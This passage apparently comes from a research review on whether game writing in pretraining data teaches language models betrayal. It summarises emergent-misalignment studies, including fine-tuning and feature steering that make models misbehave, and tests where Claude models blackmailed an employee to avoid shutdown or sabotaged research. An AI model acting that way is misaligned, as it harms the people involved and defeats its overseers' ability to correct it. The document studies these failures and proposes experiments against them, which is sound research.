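Researchers can change a model's behaviour with much less text by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. When those examples show bad behaviour, it can spread far beyond their subject, a surprising effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which an assistant gave wrong advice in a single field. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

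Their explanation has three steps:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to portray many characters, including bad ones.
2. A bad character is more likely to give wrong advice than a helpful one, so training on wrong advice makes the bad character more active.
3. That character has other habits, such as recommending crimes, and these appear too.

To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. People can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The researchers found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then steered the model with each one, by adding that pattern to its activity, and kept the ten that affected its behaviour most.

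The strongest feature, called "toxic persona," responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. One such passage quotes German airmen laughing about shooting at houses. In chat logs, the feature responds to users who ask a model to play an unscrupulous character.

Steering experiments show that the feature has some control over the behaviour. When the researchers added it to the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from models that had learned bad advice, harmful answers became much rarer. These experiments don't show which texts created the feature.

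Four of the other nine features concern fiction. One responds to sarcasm in fiction and another to conflict in fan fiction about popular franchises. These features are closer to games, but they still concern how characters talk. In the prison scene, a gloating speech by the warden seems much more likely to activate the "toxic persona" feature than the command "tell warden about Wick", which has no speaker with a personality.

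The researchers found further support when they used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving bad advice. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and after the training their reasoning sometimes mentioned an alternative character, in one case a "bad boy persona". Since a reward is only a number, the model can't have copied this character from examples in that training, and must already have been able to portray it.

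The effect needs a fairly high concentration of bad examples, and it is easy to undo. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misbehaviour appeared once about a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misbehaviour showed. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour from a model that had learned insecure code. Wrongdoing is probably a very small fraction of the game writing in a pretraining corpus, and a great deal of other training follows pretraining.

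### Tracing the features to web pages

If a model learns its bad characters during pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of page they come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A judging model counted an answer as misaligned if it made sense but clearly conflicted with human values. The researchers then selected 126 features that looked relevant and steered the original models with each one. Twenty-five of them produced misaligned answers, while features chosen at random had almost no effect. The strongest of the 25, in Gemma 3, is active on requests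 for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

Some of the 25 features sound like descriptions of game plots. One in the model Gemma 2 responds to heists, assassinations and other secret missions, and steering with it made 12.5% of answers misaligned. Another responds to disguises, bait and traps, and steering with it made 7% misaligned. For a feature in the model Qwen2.5 that responds to the idea that the end justifies the means, the figure was 16%. Text about a secret mission can therefore activate a feature that, when strengthened enough, makes a model give misaligned answers. But steering strengthens a feature far more than reading a page would.

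Next, the researchers ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each harmful feature on average. Three kinds of page kept appearing near the top:

- stories and descriptions of dark, manipulative villains
- accounts of coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who describe harming people as self-defence
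- sarcastic or mocking writing on all sorts of subjects

Many of these pages were blogs and opinion pieces on morally charged subjects. Others were character descriptions from fandom pages, where fans document fictional worlds. Fandom pages are the clearest link to games, since players write thousands of them about game characters, but the study doesn't include a count of the top pages about games.

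The sample came from the corpus behind *Olmo 3* and gave equal space to each of its 24 topics, so it should have contained about 42,000 pages about games. Vetter and colleagues name social life, politics, literature and entertainment among the topics that broadly activated the harmful features, and don't mention games. This is mildly reassuring, but the method was likely to miss walkthroughs because it averaged a feature's activity over a whole page. A long guide with a single betrayal would rank low even if the line describing it activated the feature strongly.

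### Villain pages and synthetic answers

The researchers then asked whether these pages could make a model misbehave. For three of the features, they took the 50,000 pages that most strongly activated each one and scored them for quality and harmful content. A language model wrote a question for each page so that the page could serve as an assistant's answer, and the researchers kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. In one version, another language model only tidied up the human-written text, and in the other, it wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page. The researchers did the same with random pages for comparison.

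These are the results for Gemma 3 after training on 1,000 pairs at the higher of the two learning rates that all four versions shared:

| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written villain and similar pages | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic answers inspired by the villain pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic answers inspired by random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

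The 4.58% is the highest rate any model reached after training on the human-written pages, and about a third of that model's answers made little sense. In the other two models, the selected pages did no more harm at these settings than random ones. Training on synthetic answers about the same subjects raised the rate much more and left the model mostly coherent. This also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.83% after training on answers inspired by the pages that activated a feature in Gemma 3.

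These percentages rest on few answers. The researchers asked each of the test's eight questions 30 times, so 10.42% is 25 of 240 answers and 4.58% is 11. Over both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with synthetic answers inspired by the selected pages as with those inspired by random ones. The subject of the pages therefore seems to matter, as long as the text is in a form the model can learn from.

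Vetter and colleagues propose that fine-tuning connects a bad character the model already knows to its role as the assistant, rather than creating a new one. A synthetic answer makes this connection efficiently because it shows an assistant speaking like a villain, while a page about a villain shows only that such characters exist.

Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data caused little misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code and wrong mathematical answers that people had written. Once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, under 1% of the answers were misaligned, and the "toxic persona" feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human-written data, the models became more coherent and misbehaved less. So text from a language model isn't harmful in itself. The damage in the later study probably came from the combination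 of villainous content and fluent answers in an assistant's voice.

These results are more reassuring about fandom pages than about walkthroughs. A villain's biography makes an odd reply to a user, which may be why the models trained on such pages became incoherent. A walkthrough already gives instructions to someone who wants to know what to do. As a reply to "How do I get the key?", the line "Tell warden about Wick" would look much more like an assistant's answer than most of the pages in this study. The researchers also didn't add such pages to pretraining or remove them from it, so their results can't show what a model learns from reading millions of them over a much longer period.

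### Training on an evil character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play an "evil" character and answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They fine-tuned two open models on these answers and compared them with copies fine-tuned on advice that was merely wrong.

The models trained on the evil character gave far more malicious answers, including to questions in fields that their training hadn't covered. Their scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, whereas training on wrong advice lowered scores. The researchers conclude that a model can acquire a bad character without losing general ability, and that the character matters more than the errors.

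The comparison is a little unfair, because the evil answers already contained the malice that the researchers later measured. Wrong advice produced almost no misalignment in this study, although Wang and colleagues found a good deal in GPT-4o using data from the same source. The models or each team's scoring may explain the difference. Still, the result fits the idea that models generalize more readily from a consistent character than from scattered mistakes.

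In a game script, a cruel line is usually labeled as the warden's or the player's. In this experiment, the evil character spoke in the assistant's place, and nothing marked it as fictional. Training on a script would resemble the experiment more closely if a developer turned the script into conversations in which the assistant plays the villain and the user plays everyone else.

### Closeness to the training text

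The main rival account does without characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, much as any other learned behaviour does. They measured similarity in the model's internal activity before the bad training, in this way:

1. Run the training examples through the original model and average the resulting activity.
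2. Run a new prompt through the same model and measure how far its activity lies from that average.
3. Train the model on the bad examples.
4. Score how harmful its answer to the new prompt has become.

They did this with 822 prompts and 12 combinations of models and training data. The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The researchers correlated averages from batches of up to 20 prompts, so these figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts any single answer.

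The form of the training text also mattered, as it did with the villain pages. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5%.

When they used a prompt instead of training, either telling a model to be evil or showing it examples of evil answers, distance no longer consistently predicted which answers would be harmful. They take this as evidence that bad training doesn't switch the model to a generally evil persona. In another test, they tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the pattern of activity they had linked to misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code, but misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own pattern reduced them to 1.3%, so the two kinds of bad training hadn't produced the same internal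 change.

These results count against the simplest version of the persona account, in which every kind of bad training produces the same bad character. They don't rule out a version in which training makes such a character somewhat more likely, especially in situations like the training examples. Closeness to those examples can predict which questions will get worse answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on wrong advice about cars would suggest bank robbery instead of just giving more wrong advice.

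Distance also has a practical weakness. Adding a random word or two to a prompt can change how harmful the answer is, and distance hardly predicted those changes. A measure that the researchers fitted to the trained models' answers predicted the changes better, but it is available only after the bad training.

### Losing track of characters

A third account concerns the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral values questionnaire as each of 100 people. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models and with copies trained on secure code.

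Models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. Some of this comes from fine-tuning in general, since secure code reduced consistency by an average of 60% and insecure code by 75%. But models trained on insecure code more often changed their answers substantially, rather than by a single point.

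Costa and Vicente think this collapse can happen alongside a shift towards a darker assistant. This matters for games because the argument that game text is harmless assumes a model can tell the player, the warden and the assistant apart. If bad training weakens that ability, a model could become more likely to behave like a game character in its own work. However, their experiment used code, and nothing in it suggests that reading fiction weakens the ability. A script with many distinct characters might even give a model practice at separating them.

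### What the accounts predict for game text

None of these researchers tested walkthroughs or game scripts, but their accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Walkthroughs | Game scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Models become like the AIs they read about | Almost no effect, except in games with AI characters | Effects mainly from AI characters |
| Bad training makes a bad character more active | Little effect, because lists of moves hardly portray anyone | The model learns more villains, but they stay in the background unless later training connects one to the assistant |
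| Bad behaviour spreads to similar prompts | Worse conduct in games and perhaps in how-to questions, fading elsewhere | Worse conduct in dramatic scenes, fading in ordinary work |

The last two rows differ most clearly in their predictions about plain instructions, such as walkthroughs. Suppose a user asks how to get a password from a colleague who trusts them. On the persona account, a model that has read many walkthroughs should answer much as it did before reading them, because they contained no villain to imitate. On the closeness account, a ruthless answer becomes a little more likely, because the question resembles "How do I get the key from the warden?"

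The first row can't be the full explanation, because the assistant in *Story Imprinting* learned from human characters to give rude users harmful advice. However, those characters were in a situation much like an assistant's, since someone had come to them for advice.

This suggests looking beyond the obvious villains in games. Many stories include a guide or companion who answers the player's questions and later turns out to be working for the other side. This character's role resembles an assistant's more than the player's or the warden's does, and the character often betrays the player after hours of useful advice.

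## What developers can do with game text, and how to test its effect

Developers have to decide what to do with game text before anyone has measured its effect. They have five main options, shown here with what each would do to the invented scene in which a player hands the smuggler Wick to the warden for a key:

| Option | What happens to the prison scene | Routes it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove game text | The game's text, the walkthrough and the forum comment all leave the training data | Reading, and imitation if recorded play goes too |
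| Label it as play | Each piece of the walkthrough begins with a note that these are moves in a game | Reading |
| Rewrite the scores | Informing on Wick loses points | Mainly score |
| Add examples of good conduct | New documents show somebody protecting a friend and explaining why | Reading |
| Leave the corpus alone | Nothing changes, and post-training has to teach the assistant to treat people well | All three |

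### Removing game text

Game pages make up about 3.0% of cleaned web text, so a developer who removed them would lose little data. Tice and colleagues removed three times as much when they filtered out writing about AI, and their filtered model still averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. None of those tests covers games, though, and a model trained without game text would presumably be worse at helping someone who is stuck in *Zork I* or writing a visual novel.

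Removing text can also weaken a model's judgement. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on web text with different amounts of toxic writing removed. The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Filtering also lowered question-answering scores in most subject areas.

Removing the right pages is also hard. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that harm often depends on context, which simple rules and narrowly trained classifiers miss. A filter for offensive wording would probably keep "tell warden about Wick" and might delete a forum post calling the player a monster. Filtering out everything about games would delete both, along with many harmless pages, such as those on chess openings.

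### Whether a model needs to read about wrongdoing

The main argument against removal is that a model without this text would lack the context to recognise wrongdoing. It goes like this:

1. A model can reliably turn down a bad option only if it recognises the option as bad.
2. It learns to do so from text in which people commit, consider, condemn or refuse such acts.
3. Removing game writing removes some of that text.
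4. The model will meet similar choices anyway, in later training or in its work.
5. So it will be less prepared for them.

Tice and colleagues similarly note that their filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it probably learned little about what makes an action harmful there. Li and colleagues found that training on some 4chan text made models easier to steer away from abuse. They recommend designing pretraining and post-training together instead of judging the pretrained model alone.

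Reinforcement learning strengthens the argument. A model that has never read about players exploiting a game can still discover exploits by trial and error. If it has also never read that people treat exploits as part of playing, it has less reason to limit what it learns to games.

For betrayal in general, the argument is fairly weak, because novels and court reports would still teach a model what betrayal is and why people resent it. Game writing also teaches that some betrayals are only moves in a game, which could help a model keep that behaviour within games. Still, the filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained showed no visible harm from its ignorance, and it behaved better than the ordinary one.

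### Labelling game text as play

Developers could keep the text and add a label that supplies the missing context. They can already sort web pages by topic automatically, so adding a line such as "The following are moves in a game" would take little extra work. They would need to repeat it in every piece of a long walkthrough. The insecure-code result gives some reason to think labels would help, since explicitly requesting the insecure code kept the misbehaviour from spreading.

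But a model can misapply behaviour even when its training examples make the context plain. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was acceptable in its context. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping and sharing data, such as research data that other scientists would need to check a result. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would be wrong, such as how a mobile app should handle its users' private data.

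The models gave misaligned answers to between 0.2% and 2.4% of the privacy questions before training, and to between 12% and 31% afterwards. Training on choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about fairness between men and women, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

A third set of examples is closer to games because it describes dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs in a documentary or soldiers fighting in combat, without recommending them. After training on these examples, the two Qwen models gave unsafe answers to questions about people's physical safety 17% to 18% of the time, up from 6% to 7%. The two Llama models' rates started at 21% and 26%, and each rose by about six percentage points.

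Bakman and colleagues found that the model represented the original and new questions similarly before training, and that training shifted both representations in a similar direction. Rewording the new questions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A request for a key in a game and a request for a password at work might be similar enough for the same thing to happen.

General safety training didn't reliably help, even when safety examples outnumbered examples of the original advice four to one. Training on good answers to the kind of question the model had answered badly worked much better. This suggests that a developer who labels game text should also train the assistant on examples of keeping a colleague's confidence at work.

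The result is a reason for caution about labels, but it did not test them. The examples named their settings but included no statement that the advice applied only there, and they all taught the same behaviour. Game writing is much more varied, and models are trained on it along with a vast amount of other text.

### Rewriting the scores

Changing a game's points matters mainly when developers train a model to earn them. Replacing "+10" with "−10" in a walkthrough would mostly give the model false information about the game.

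Even on the score route, removing the ten points for informing on Wick isn't enough. The treasure would still make the betrayal worth 16.2 points, so the game would have to deduct more than that to make refusal the better choice.

Suppose, however, that the programmer also lets the player pick the lock, which takes one move longer. The treasure is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.58 to a player who picks the lock. A deduction of 2 points for betraying Wick would leave the betrayal worth 14.2, so a model would do better to pick the lock. Betrayal is much easier to discourage when the game offers another way to win.

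Finding the acts to penalise takes the most work. The students who marked them in the Infocom games took six months. An artificial conscience is faster, but it makes mistakes.

Developers who train models on game scores can't safely skip this work. Kutasov and colleagues have some of the most successful methods for improving a model's character, but they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

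### A test that reads like a story

Adding examples of good conduct makes the most sense if models fall back on what they read in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether they do, after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

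The researchers considered three explanations for the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident. It might have spread from other training, such as training to make the model more capable. Or safety training might have left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools for sending emails or running programs. They suggest that when a test gave the model tools and a dilemma, it took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might. They think it had most likely learned what to expect of such AIs from science fiction.

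In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the scenario named the AI Claude, and much more often when it gave the AI a randomly chosen name. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. The result doesn't show that the model thought it was in a story, since a habit tied to the name would have the same effect.

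Their evidence against the other explanations is less convincing. Models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, but those runs used tasks aimed at reducing harm, so they are weak evidence about whether training on coding or mathematics had contributed to the problem.

If the researchers are right, game writing has the most influence in situations that post-training barely covers. An agent that has to get past a rival to reach a locked file, for example, might draw on what it read about players in similar situations. But none of the experiments separated the influence of games from the influence of other fiction.

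### Adding examples of good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to change what the model would fall back on. They trained it on invented documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that follow it. The documents resembled blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and few concerned blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

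One batch of about 12,000 stories showed an AI in ordinary situations, setting boundaries, coping with its own mistakes or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the attention to psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

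The improvement also survived reinforcement learning, at least when the training was aimed at reducing harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues, a second on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training.

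The three copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those the documents had covered. In realistic conversations, the copies that had read good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read bad examples did better than the one that had read good ones.

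Each company used roughly 300 million tokens or more, so the amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described the character that later training would reinforce, and many of its stories explained the character's reasons. OpenAI's documents were about assorted fictional AIs, and later training didn't build on them. A developer who adds good stories about games should therefore probably connect them to the assistant, and shouldn't expect a heroic player to be enough.

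Adding text modestly reduces a model's ability. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, models trained on good examples averaged two to four percentage points lower on the general tests. The researchers think part of the drop may have come from adding any text at all to a corpus that its makers had tuned for several of those tests.

### Leaving the corpus alone

A developer who leaves game text in the training data has to rely on post-training to stop any bad effects. The obvious method is to train the model on situations like the ones in which it fails. Kutasov and colleagues did this with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled their tests. In each example, the assistant could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

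They then produced new answers for the same kind of situation, with the assistant discussing its ethical reasons instead of just avoiding the bad option. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

About 3 million tokens of examples that hardly resembled the tests worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. One user, who protected a power grid from hackers, asked whether automatic defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant went through the risks and left the decision to the people responsible. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader check of its behaviour.

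The rate of misconduct seems to have depended on the quality of the reasoning. It was 19% when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

When a player asks on a forum whether to hand Wick over and someone replies with reasons for and against, the thread has much the same form as the advice that worked so well. A walkthrough in which the player happens to spare Wick shows the right action without a reason, like the first set of near-copies. Post-training examples are far more concentrated than forum threads, so the comparison suggests which text is worth keeping, but not how much it would help.

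Training on near-copies of a test can also mislead a developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a developer could train an assistant never to betray Wick, get a perfect score on prison scenes, and still have an assistant that betrays colleagues.

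Anthropic's researchers were still concerned about this at the end of 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier successes therefore don't show that post-training would correct bad norms a model had learned from games.

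*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for confidence. In the study, AI agents devised post-training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each problem on the tests used to develop them, on a held-out test, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

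Those ten problems already had good public tests, so the agents could tell whether a method was working. No such test exists for betrayal learned from games. Nobody has shown that ordinary game text does any harm, so leaving the corpus alone is a reasonable choice for now, but a developer who does so ought to build a test for learned betrayal.

### An experiment with three corpora

The direct way to settle the matter is to train models that differ only in the game writing they read. Three corpora of equal size would be enough for the main comparison:

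- **Game text kept.** This is ordinary web text, including its game pages. Where a game rewards a wrong act, the researchers add a player's remark about something else, such as the difficulty of the puzzle.
- **Game text removed.** The researchers replace the game pages with pages in the same formats on other subjects, such as forum threads about cooking and guides to mending bicycles.
- **Game text kept with moral commentary.** This matches the first corpus, except that the added remarks are about the act, such as a player's regret at giving Wick up.

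The neutral remarks control for the text that commentary adds along with moral judgement. The remarks and the commentary should be equally long and come from the same source. Replacing game pages with others in the same format matters too, because otherwise the second model would also be trained on fewer forums and guides. Filling the gap with repeated pages, as Tice and colleagues did, is simpler but changes the amount of repetition.

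Rewarded wrongdoing may be so rare in ordinary game writing that the first two models behave alike. That result would reassure a developer about ordinary web text, but not about a large collection of game scripts. Training another model on a fourth corpus, with about 5 billion tokens of game text in which betrayal is rewarded, would show whether more of this text changes the model's behavior. The earlier pretraining experiment used about the same number of tokens of bad examples.

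All the models should then get the same post-training. Tice and colleagues trained theirs on 2.15 million conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Given what OpenAI found, researchers should add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and test the models before and after each stage.

The tests should take place outside games and cover three kinds of wrongdoing:

- **Betrayal:** a colleague tells the model in confidence that she is looking for another job, and a manager offers it a bigger budget in return for the names of people who might leave.
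- **Deception:** the model has missed a deadline, and the client asks whether the work is ready.
- **Hoarding:** several teams share a limited amount of computing time, and the model can reserve far more than its task needs.

Each situation should have a plain version and a dramatic one, perhaps with a vault and a rival, to show whether any effect depends on the situation resembling a game. Researchers could also vary the AI's name, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Broad safety tests wouldn't be enough, because in the research on context confusion they barely detected problems that were obvious in the affected subject area.

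Ideally the model would carry out these tasks instead of choosing between two written options. Tice and colleagues used written options because models with 6.9 billion parameters can't manage long tasks that require tools. A more realistic test would need larger models, which cost more to train.

Game text does harm if the model trained without it betrays people least. If that model betrays people most, the argument about missing context is right. If the model trained on moral commentary does best, developers should keep the games and look for more player commentary on them.

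### How many answers and how many training runs

Suppose that one model chooses the wrong action 45% of the time, like the ordinary model in the 2026 pretraining study, and another 48%. That difference is about half of what 5 billion tokens of bad examples about AI produced on the main questions, so it is a reasonable size to look for. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the 5% level). The number of independent answers needed from each group is then approximately:

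n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.45 and 0.48, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2496) / 0.0009, or about 4,330 answers per group.

The answers have to be independent, and asking the same question eight times doesn't provide eight independent answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, each group needs 1 + (7 × 0.5) = 4.5 times as many answers. That comes to about 19,500 answers, or 2,436 questions each asked in eight ways.

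Comparing three corpora on three kinds of wrongdoing also means making nine comparisons, which increases the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by nine and raises the basic requirement from 4,330 to about 7,200 answers.

The researchers need to train several models on each corpus, because two models trained on the same text can differ if they started from different random numbers or read the pages in a different order. Collecting thousands of answers takes much less compute than training another model, but with only one model per corpus, those answers would give a very precise measure of the difference between two particular models without showing whether the games had caused it. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from one run to the next, but they trained each of their own models only once, so their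 results can't confirm it.

The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If models trained on the same corpus had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (roughly how far a typical model falls from the average), detecting a 3-point difference between corpora would take about eight runs per corpus, even with unlimited answers from each model. One run at the scale of the 2026 study takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for training. Three corpora with eight runs each would take 480,000 hours, or 20 days on 1,000 chips.

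A pilot could use less compute by adding the game text only at the end of training. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents this way, using 1 billion tokens of extra training split evenly between those documents and text from the previous stage. If compute time is proportional to the amount of text, one such run would take about 36 hours on an H100, and 24 runs would take fewer than 900 hours. The runs would all start from the same pretrained model, so their results would probably vary less than those of full runs.

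The pilot would be more likely than the full experiment to find a problem, because bad examples did much more harm when introduced late. A clear difference would justify the full runs. If the pilot found no clear difference, game pages scattered through pretraining would probably have little effect too, although OpenAI suggests that the effects of text introduced earlier may better survive reinforcement learning.
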